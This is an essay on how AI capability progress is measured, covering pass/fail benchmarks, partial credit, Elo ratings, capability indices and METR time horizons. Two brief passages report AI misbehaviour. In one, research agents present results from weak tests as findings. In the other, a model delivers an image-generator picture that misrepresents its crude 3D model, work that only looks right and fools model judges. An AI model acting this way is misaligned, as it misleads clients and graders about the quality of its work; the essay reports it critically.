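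The method is called a shadow evaluation. It used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question, six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for computing. The agent had open access to the web but couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published it. It had to write a paper worthy of a top conference, and the original authors reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

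The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions close to those the authors had chosen. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The best individual mark was 3 out of 4, for the first paper's originality.

The reviewers' main objection was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested promising hypotheses on small datasets, either invented or picked by hand, and dropped them when the results were poor. They presented these negative results as findings, although the tests were too weak to show whether the hypotheses were true. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

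The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that the agents had less trouble noticing that their work was below the bar than knowing what to do about it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early beliefs.

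Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. If an agent could satisfy reviewers like these half the time, it would still be rejected both times in one out of four such pairs. At 95% confidence, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. That makes it less likely that the first agent's software caused the failures, but the evidence still covers only two research questions.

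The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Two of the researchers acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating AI research, and say they sought collaborators who don't all share it. With marks as low as 1 and 2, mild bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. The study is most valuable for its reviews and the agents' logs, which show in detail how the work went wrong.

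### Arguments for a fixed bar

A client deciding whether to hire a freelancer or use an AI needs to know how often the AI will deliver something usable. A pass rate measures this directly, while an average of partial scores can be badly misleading. *EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2026) gave agents 461 research tasks drawn from 51 published papers. The agents scored between 20% and 35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as its design or code, but produced a complete experiment that ran correctly only 0.5% of the time.

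Work that only looks right also earns no credit under a fixed standard. One RLI client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but it used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A human grader who opens the 3D model sees these flaws at once.

Model judges are much easier to fool than human graders. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it on older agents until its overall pass rate matched the human graders' 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well, so it could still help with a slope reading, but it put the level for these two models at more than twice what human graders found.

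The argument about replacement has limits, though, because RLI projects come with all the necessary information and need no conversation with the client. Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores on such benchmarks would leave people with jobs, but they would spend more of their time delegating and checking. The pass rate would also have to be very high, since a client whose AI succeeds on half of all projects still has to inspect every one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that unsupervised economic work demands near-perfect reliability.

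### Arguments against it

The main drawback of a fixed bar is that work that falls short of it earns no credit. On 16 June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) correctly reported that the best RLI score had "barely moved" since launch and was still under 5%. Within three weeks, Import AI reported a best score more than six times the launch figure. Anyone who had inferred slow progress from the June article would have been badly wrong about July, although new models and a more generous setup both contributed to the change.

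Even the July scores leave out a lot of improvement. The Center for AI Safety shows three projects side by side: an engagement ring, an animated advertisement and the bathroom. Fable 5's ring is much better than earlier attempts, and the newer models' animations are smoother and their floor plans more accurate. None of Fable 5's three deliverables would be accepted as finished work, so they get the same pass/fail score as an empty submission.

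The standard also depends on who is judging. The RLI's "reasonable client" is a role that trained graders play, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what helps graders think like paying customers instead of reacting to surface features. At launch, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to produce, while the median project had cost $200. Some clients would accept a mediocre logo at that price, but the graders judged whether it could replace the commissioned work. The standard also varies between projects, because it is whatever the original freelancer delivered.

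Any judge would reject an empty file, and many rejections at launch were of that kind, so the pass rate isn't arbitrary. But Mazeika and colleagues expect their graders to agree less often as the AI's deliverables become more complex.

### Would professionals always pass?

In the RLI, freelancers have a 100% pass rate by construction, because their own work is the standard. Nobody asked a second freelancer to do the same project and had graders compare the two. Some second attempts would surely fail. If, for example, 60% of them passed, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about a quarter of the human rate rather than less than a sixth.

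Professionals fail quite often where evaluators have checked. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. Research papers do worse. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The second figure is higher because the committees accepted few papers, so their disagreements affected a large share of those. An AI whose papers were exactly as good as the accepted ones would pass about half the time.

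The shadow evaluations have no human comparison of this kind. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and another team of researchers might also have failed to produce a publishable paper in six days. However, lack of time does not convincingly explain the agents' failure, because they stopped with hours left.

Costa argues that a human baseline should specify who the people are and how expert they are, give them the same tools and time as the AI, and include repeated measurements. This would be affordable for the RLI, since commissioning 50 randomly chosen projects again would cost about $30,000 at the original prices. That sample would estimate the human pass rate to within about 14 percentage points. Without that estimate, a future score that levelled off at 70% would be hard to interpret, because the models might have stalled or caught up with the freelancers.

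## Instruments that track the rate of improvement

To measure progress below the professional bar, evaluators need a score with more steps than pass and fail, and they need to know how much improvement one step represents. Four instruments are in common use, each with its own unit.

| Instrument | What evaluators record | Unit of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | How many requirements an output meets | One more requirement met |
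| Pairwise ratings | Which of two outputs a grader prefers | Rating points, which convert into a chance of being preferred |
| Capability index | Scores on many benchmarks | Points on a scale with an arbitrary zero |
| Time horizon | Success or failure on tasks that people have also timed | Minutes or hours of human work, usually read in doublings |

### Partial credit

A small experiment from August 2026 shows how partial credit can reveal progress that pass/fail grading misses. A researcher asked twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method.

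In the 2018 experiment, the judge is a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels of an image. For each image, one debater argues for the correct digit and another for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen six and picks a winner. The untrained debaters choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and favours moves that tend to win. A correct reproduction therefore needs both a judge trained on sparse pixels and a working debate game.

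The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

| Models | What the attempts were like |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Began the digit classifier but soon got lost |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the classifier correctly, but didn't train it on sparse pixels, made the debaters play at random, or had other conceptual faults |
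| GPT-4 | Got neither the judge nor the debate game right |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Left placeholder functions where the hardest parts should have been |
| GPT-4o | Left placeholders or got the tree search wrong |
| o1 | Built a genuine tree search and debate in one attempt of three |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Wrote mostly correct code with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Reproduced most of the experiment in most attempts, and in all three by GPT-5.6 |

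Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seems to appear suddenly on a pass/fail chart. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which the researcher says was three years before attempts began to pass.

The researcher also argues that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to check. The early attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have found little difference between them. Once models began writing partial implementations, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks that seem unverifiable today might become easier to grade in the same way.

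This is good evidence that a run of failures can hide progress, but much weaker evidence about judgment. Reproducing a published experiment is mostly coding, and the researcher could list the requirements only because the 2018 paper had already specified what to build. Nobody has such a list for a new research idea. The paper had also been public for years, so later models may have seen more discussion of it in training. The exact shape of the rise means little because it is based on one task, three attempts per model and one person's list.

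The requirement is also a rough unit, because requirements differ in importance. Some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 omitted a minus sign on the lying debater's turns, which turned the contest into a cooperative game. That error might lower the score by one requirement out of 14, even though the program no longer tests debate at all. Meeting a requirement to load the images properly would raise the score by the same amount. Giving the minus sign more weight would help, but the evaluator would have to decide how much more, and the measured rate of progress would depend on that decision.

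### Pairwise ratings

Graders can avoid setting weights by saying only which of two outputs is better. Elo ratings, like those of the Remote Labor Index and GDPval-AA, summarise such verdicts in one number per model. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a grader prefers A's output is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400))

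Equal ratings give A a 50% chance of winning. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Evaluators usually count a tie as half a win, and they choose the ratings that best fit all the verdicts together.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, so evaluators can fix one rating at any number. The 400 in the Elo formula is also a convention. Rating differences are log-odds on a different scale, and each additional 100 points adds about 0.58 to the log-odds of winning a comparison.

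Ratings based on pairwise preferences have no maximum. If graders prefer each new model's legal memos to its predecessor's 64% of the time, the ratings rise by 100 points per release, whether the memos are far below the professional standard or far above it.

However, an Elo rating reflects how consistently graders prefer a model's outputs, and they can consistently prefer outputs that are only slightly better. Suppose model B writes the same memos as model A but with a tidier layout, so a partner prefers B's version 90% of the time. B then leads A by 382 points. Suppose model C gives much better legal advice than A in half of its memos and is indistinguishable from A in the rest. If C wins the first half and ties the second, it scores 75% and leads A by 191 points, which is half of B's lead even though C's improvement is more substantial.

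Careless grading makes progress look slower in pairwise comparisons, as it does with pass rates. If graders give the wrong verdict in a random fifth of comparisons, a true gap of 100 points measures as 59, and a true gap of 400 points measures as 187. How much the gap shrinks also depends on which models the evaluator pairs. At the same error rate, five models spaced 100 points apart would seem to span 236 points if graders compared only neighbours, but 187 if they compared the first directly with the last.

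### A capability index

Partial credit and pairwise ratings require models to attempt the same tasks. Over several years, models outgrow any one set of tasks, and when evaluators replace those tasks, the series breaks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many benchmarks into one scale so that the series can continue. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

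The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, because scores then rise gradually as models improve, and high if the questions are all about equally hard.
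- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. It reverses the log-odds calculation, so α(*C* − *D*) is the log-odds of the predicted score.

GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. With a slope of 1, it predicts 40% and 66%. The same gain in capability can therefore look much larger on one benchmark than on another.

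Overlaps between benchmarks make it possible to place old and new models on the same scale. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, because the old one scores nearly zero on hard tests and the new one gets nearly full marks on easy ones. A model released between them can link the two by sharing an easy test with the first and a hard test with the second. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

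The scores don't determine the scale's unit or its zero point. Doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every α gives exactly the same predictions, and so does adding the same amount to every *C* and *D*. Ho and colleagues therefore give one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They acknowledge that GPT-5's figure of about 2.6 means little by itself, and suggest reading gains as multiples of a familiar one. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, for example, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half that distance above GPT-4. But people have only a vague sense of how much better GPT-5 is than GPT-4, which gives them little idea of what a model two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

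On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A difference of 0.55 units is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so it does not assume a linear trend.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues accept isn't true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the trend. OpenAI keeps an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The frontier on that version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate is 14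 points a year from late 2024 onwards. The different periods could also explain some of the gap.

For legal memos and research proposals, the choice of benchmarks matters more than the statistics. An index can include only tasks that someone has made into a benchmark, and most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check. The index could therefore grow faster even if the memos improve no faster than before.

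### The time horizon

METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI capability in human working time. Most people have some idea of what a two-hour task is, whereas index points have no everyday meaning.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

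ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The number *a* reflects the agent's overall strength, and *b* is the duration slope, the fall in log-odds each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80% success it is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*).

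The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals who were timed had little background on each task, so METR compares a task's length with the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. An employee who knew the project would take less time.

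| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |

The first figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and the last two come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

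METR summarises the growth in horizons as a doubling time. When it enlarged its task suite in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days across the whole series from 2019, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. The more recent doubling time is nearer four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR tested straight-line and hyperbolic trends on its 2025 data and found that an exponential fitted much better.

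By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. If horizons double every four months, that range covers over 14 months of progress. Cotra adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that many of those have human completion times that are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

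The statistical choices matter more as this happens. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress. That is small compared with the long-run trend, but a correction that falls mainly on the newest models can easily change whether the end of the curve seems to bend upwards.

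METR published results from a second task suite on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that test judgment, on which models did worse than people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks of about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. Experts estimated the human times for the longest tasks, so errors in their estimates for a week's work would directly affect the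 trend.

### Equal multiples and equal gains

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is the same height as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. This scale treats each doubling of human time as adding the same difficulty for an AI. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

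They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, *f*, that all the models share. In their simpler version, with *b* also the same for every model, the formula becomes

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b f*(log₂ *t*)

The curve can rise at any rate or stay flat, but it cannot fall. The second version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, and allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together.

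The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. In that flat part, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI, so a slight improvement can raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour. The second tenfold rise is a much larger gain because nearly all of it is in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

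To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted each version on four and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions scored better on average than a straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

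The finding affects the GPT-4 era most. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curve nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives little reason to doubt the recent growth in horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also say they aren't challenging the exponential trend. Their second version estimates each model's ability without a unit of time, and when they rescaled those estimates to METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track a consistent underlying ability quite well, but the conversion of that ability into minutes is doubtful.

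That conversion may fail again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship found for tasks shorter than a day to continue beyond that. A flat stretch between one week and one month would make horizons jump after a small improvement, while a steep one would make steady improvement look like a stall. They recommend publishing the fitted curve beside the horizons so that readers can see such stretches.

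In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed, whether the task is short or long. METR found this for questions about videos, and the Remote Labor Index has the same problem. A time horizon could still be calculated from results like these, but a longer horizon wouldn't mean that the model could do harder work. Legal memos may be similar, since a long memo that follows a standard form could easily be simpler for a model than a short one on a novel question.

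### The objection that capability has no unit

Flexible curves can repair the link between time and difficulty, but Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. He argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. In his view, no such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks and horizons measure something related to capability, but equal gains on them may reflect different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale.

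A hypothetical series of five models shows how much can depend on this.

| Model | Success rate | Log-odds of success | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 95% | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 98% | 4 | 56 |

Progress slows when measured in percentage points, from a gain of 23 to a gain of 3. In log-odds, the gain is constant. In tasks per failure, progress accelerates, from a gain of less than 2 to about 35. All three columns describe the same results, and none is the correct one in general. A law firm that checks every memo anyway might care most about percentage points, while a firm that wants to stop checking would care about tasks per failure.

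The published trends have the same ambiguity. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted METR's horizons fairly well (*R*² = 0.85) with the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the index score and the result is in minutes. If *C* rises by 0.55 each year, the index follows a straight line, but the predicted horizons grow exponentially, by more than sevenfold a year.

A recent claim of acceleration also depends on the scale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about the index's trend but not about how much improvement each point represents. If a point at the top represented about half as much improvement as a point lower down,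 there would be no acceleration. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real gain, and that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. It also thought the figure could prove too low if automating research speeds up progress further.

### Replies to the objection

Some useful claims need only the order of the models. If one company's model reaches a score in March that a rival's model reached the previous September, the first company is six months behind, and rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't alter that. The lag is measured in calendar time, a unit nobody disputes, and it works well for comparing companies or countries. It can't show whether the leading models are improving faster than before, because there are no models ahead of them to measure against.

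Another approach is to borrow a unit from outside AI, as the time horizon does with human completion time, and test how well it fits. Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests. The outside measure should predict which tasks are hard for AI, and equal steps in it should correspond to equal steps in difficulty. On METR's software tasks, human completion time passes the first test overall but fails the second between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian measure difficulty on a log-odds scale, so someone who rejects that scale could also reject the finding about equal steps.

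Evaluators can also check whether a conclusion holds on different scales. Acceleration that appears in an index, in the logarithm of the time horizon and in expert ratings is harder to dismiss than acceleration that appears in only one of them. However, the close match between METR's horizons and other ability estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Elo ratings, the index and the horizon formula are all based on the same assumed logistic relationship. Their agreement shows that they order and space the models alike, but that spacing might still have little to do with practical value.

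A particular user can measure improvement by its practical value. The law firm could record how many minutes a partner spends bringing each memo up to standard. A fall from 120 minutes to 90 saves as much time as a fall from 30 to none, so the measure registers gains long before any memo is ready to send unchanged. It would apply only to that firm's memos and its partners' standards. It would also take far more work to collect than a benchmark score, since a partner has to finish every memo.

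## Why the two kinds of instrument can disagree about the same models

A law firm could give the same memos to a partner who accepts or rejects them, a grader with a rubric, and a statistician who fits a time horizon. The three could reach different conclusions about how much the models have improved without anyone making a mistake, because arithmetic alone can produce much of the disagreement.

### Gains below the bar

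Suppose the quality of a model's memos follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the partner accepts any memo that scores at least 85. The pass rate is the share of the curve above 85.

| Average quality | Distance from the bar | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 standard deviations below | About 0% |
| 70 | 3 below | 0.1% |
| 80 | 1 below | 16% |
| 90 | 1 above | 84% |

The average rises by ten points each time, but the pass rate rises by 0.1 points, then 16, then 68. Someone who followed only the pass rate would see a stall and then a breakthrough. If the firm tested 100 memos from the model that averages 70, there is an 87% chance that none would pass, so the pass rate probably wouldn't distinguish that model from the one that averages 60.

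The pass rates also depend on the spread. With a standard deviation of 10, the same four averages give 0.6%, 7%, 31% and 69%, a much steadier climb.

The calculation also works in reverse. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. If the quality of the deliverables follows a bell curve, the average went from 1.96 standard deviations below the bar to 1.00 below. That is an improvement of nearly one standard deviation, and one more would bring the pass rate to 50%. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether quality follows a bell curve, and the later agents also had more time and money.

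Small gains are much easier to detect when average quality is near the pass mark. In the MIT survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits. The average rating was 6.92, with a standard deviation of 1.94. If the ratings followed a bell curve, raising that average by a tenth of a point would add about two percentage points to the pass rate. The same shift in standard deviations would have added about 0.3 percentage points to the best launch score on the Remote Labor Index, or less than one project in 240.

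### Requirements that must all hold

Many evaluators pass an output only if it meets every item on a list. The replication experiment, for example, has 14 requirements. If a model meets each requirement with the same probability, and failures are independent, its pass rate is that probability raised to the 14th power.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
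| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The left column is also the average partial credit. The pass rate rises by only 4 points when average partial credit goes from 50% to 80%, but by 64 points when it goes from 90% to 99%.

The number of criteria therefore has a large effect on the pass rate. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, has about four criteria per task, all of them required. If failures are independent, a model that meets each criterion 80% of the time passes 41% of tasks with four criteria and 4% of tasks with 14. Tasks with few criteria can still be hard. Investment banking tasks in *APEX-Agents* have fewer criteria because more of them ask for a single figure, and getting that figure right requires updating many intermediate values correctly.

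Some criteria are also less central than others. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, 87 criteria check that the answer names the files the agent used, as requested. Grading is all-or-nothing, so an agent that reaches the right conclusion but leaves out a file name fails the task.

Failures are often correlated, though. A model that misunderstands a request tends to miss several requirements at once. Suppose a model understands the task in 61% of its attempts and then meets each requirement 99% of the time. In its other attempts, it meets each one half the time. It still meets 80% of requirements on average, but it passes 53% of the time instead of 4%. If it understood the task in 82% of attempts, its average would be 90% and its pass rate 71%. Clustered failures raise the pass rate for a given average and remove most of the late jump.

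Requirements can also conflict. A memo may have to cover every issue and stay under two pages, and a model may manage one only by giving up the other. If it misses exactly one of the 14 requirements on every attempt, it scores 93% on partial credit but never passes. With the same average score but independent failures, it would pass 35% of the time.

### The debate over sudden abilities

Researchers had already argued about this arithmetic as it applies to model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes one case in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

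Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. A model that gets each token (here, roughly a digit) right with probability *p* gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with a probability of about *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For three-digit answers, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The last gain is still the largest, but it covers a 13-fold increase in model size, while the first covers only a doubling. Digit accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling of size at first and 13 later, so the sudden jump disappears.

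Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication and addition problems. When they required exact answers, performance on longer answers rose abruptly. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, small models also scored above chance on problems that had seemed entirely beyond them.

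Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics. Exact string match requires every token to be right, like a rubric on which every item must pass. Multiple-choice grade also sets a threshold, since it gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The 92% is less striking if BIG-Bench uses these two metrics often. Google's LaMDA models provide more direct evidence, because their jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

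"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" doesn't claim that abilities never appear suddenly, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought it hadn't refuted the idea of emergence. Berti and colleagues note that Wei's team had found sharp jumps on four kinds of task, including French-to-English translation, even when answers could earn partial credit.

Later experiments also found patterns that a change of metric doesn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of three sizes and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark, all three performed at chance until their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predicted text, fell to about 2.2. Their scores then climbed gradually rather than jumping. The probability they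 assigned to the right answer followed the same pattern, so all-or-nothing scoring wasn't the cause. This is a problem for slope readings, because even a graded score would have shown no progress during the early period when the models were getting better at predicting text.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that combines sudden and gradual change. They randomly reset the upper part of a small language model and retrained it, 80 times for each mix of training data. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some runs never learned to answer in multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while the rest did learn. The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. In a separate experiment on adding long numbers, the average result improved fairly smoothly with model size, but the most common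 result jumped.

If frontier models behave the same way, some of the jump between two releases could be due to chance, because evaluators have only one version of each release to test. Retraining a frontier model dozens of times to find out would be too expensive. Berti and colleagues also describe a study in which Sun and Wang compared thousands of models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because pooling many models could smooth out jumps in individual ones.

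The choice of metric therefore explains many apparent jumps but probably not all of them. For professional work, a jump in the pass rate can matter even if ability has improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they knew of no study of whether human judgments have thresholds. A partner's decision to send a memo does have a threshold. The partner has to spend time on a memo just below it but not on one just above it, so a sudden rise in the pass rate is a real change in how useful the model is.

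### When the last requirement is the hard one

Partial credit can mislead in the other direction. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low.

The problem is worse when one requirement is much harder than the others. Suppose a model meets each of 13 requirements 96% of the time, and the 14th only 12% of the time. Its average is 90%, the same as that of a model that meets every requirement 90% of the time, but it meets all 14 in only 7% of attempts, compared with 23% for the other model. Perfecting the 13 easy requirements would raise its average to 94% but its pass rate to only 12%. In a legal memo, the easy requirements might cover citations, deadlines and format, while the hard one is whether the client should settle. A forecaster who extends the partial-credit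 trend to 100% assumes that advice on settling will improve as the formatting did.

Failed work often earns high partial credit. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks with about eight criteria each, the weakest agent met 29% of a task's criteria on average and the strongest met 81%. The best agents met most criteria even on tasks they failed. Whether they were close to success depends on which criteria they missed.

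Weighting the criteria can help. If the hard requirement in the memo example carried half the weight, the model's score would be 54% instead of 90%. But weights usually reflect importance, and an important requirement may be easy to meet. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a desktop computer, reports both a weighted share of the criteria met and a "perfect" score that requires all of them. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, distinguishes critical failures, which make the work unusable, from major ones, which seriously impair it. An evaluator could report the share of outputs without a critical failure, so that a badly formatted memo doesn't count the same as one that gives the wrong advice.

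### Converting success into hours

Time horizons can make a modest gain look very large. Suppose a model's log-odds of success fall by *b* when a task is ten times longer, and that successive models gain *g* in log-odds each year on tasks of every length:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *g* × years − *b* log₁₀(*t*)

Here *b* is the duration slope per tenfold increase in length, which is about 3.3 times the slope per doubling in METR's formula. For the success rate *p* to stay the same as models improve, log₁₀(*t*) has to grow by *g*/*b* a year. A doubling adds 0.301 to log₁₀(*t*), so the horizon doubles every 0.301*b*/*g* years.

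A flat duration slope therefore gives a short doubling time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that *b* is 0.27 for the tasks in their survey and 1.08 for METR's software tasks. The table applies the same hypothetical gain, *g* = 0.4, to both, starting from a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| | *b* = 0.27 | *b* = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 40-hour tasks after one year | 60% | 60% |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 2.4 months | 9.8 months |
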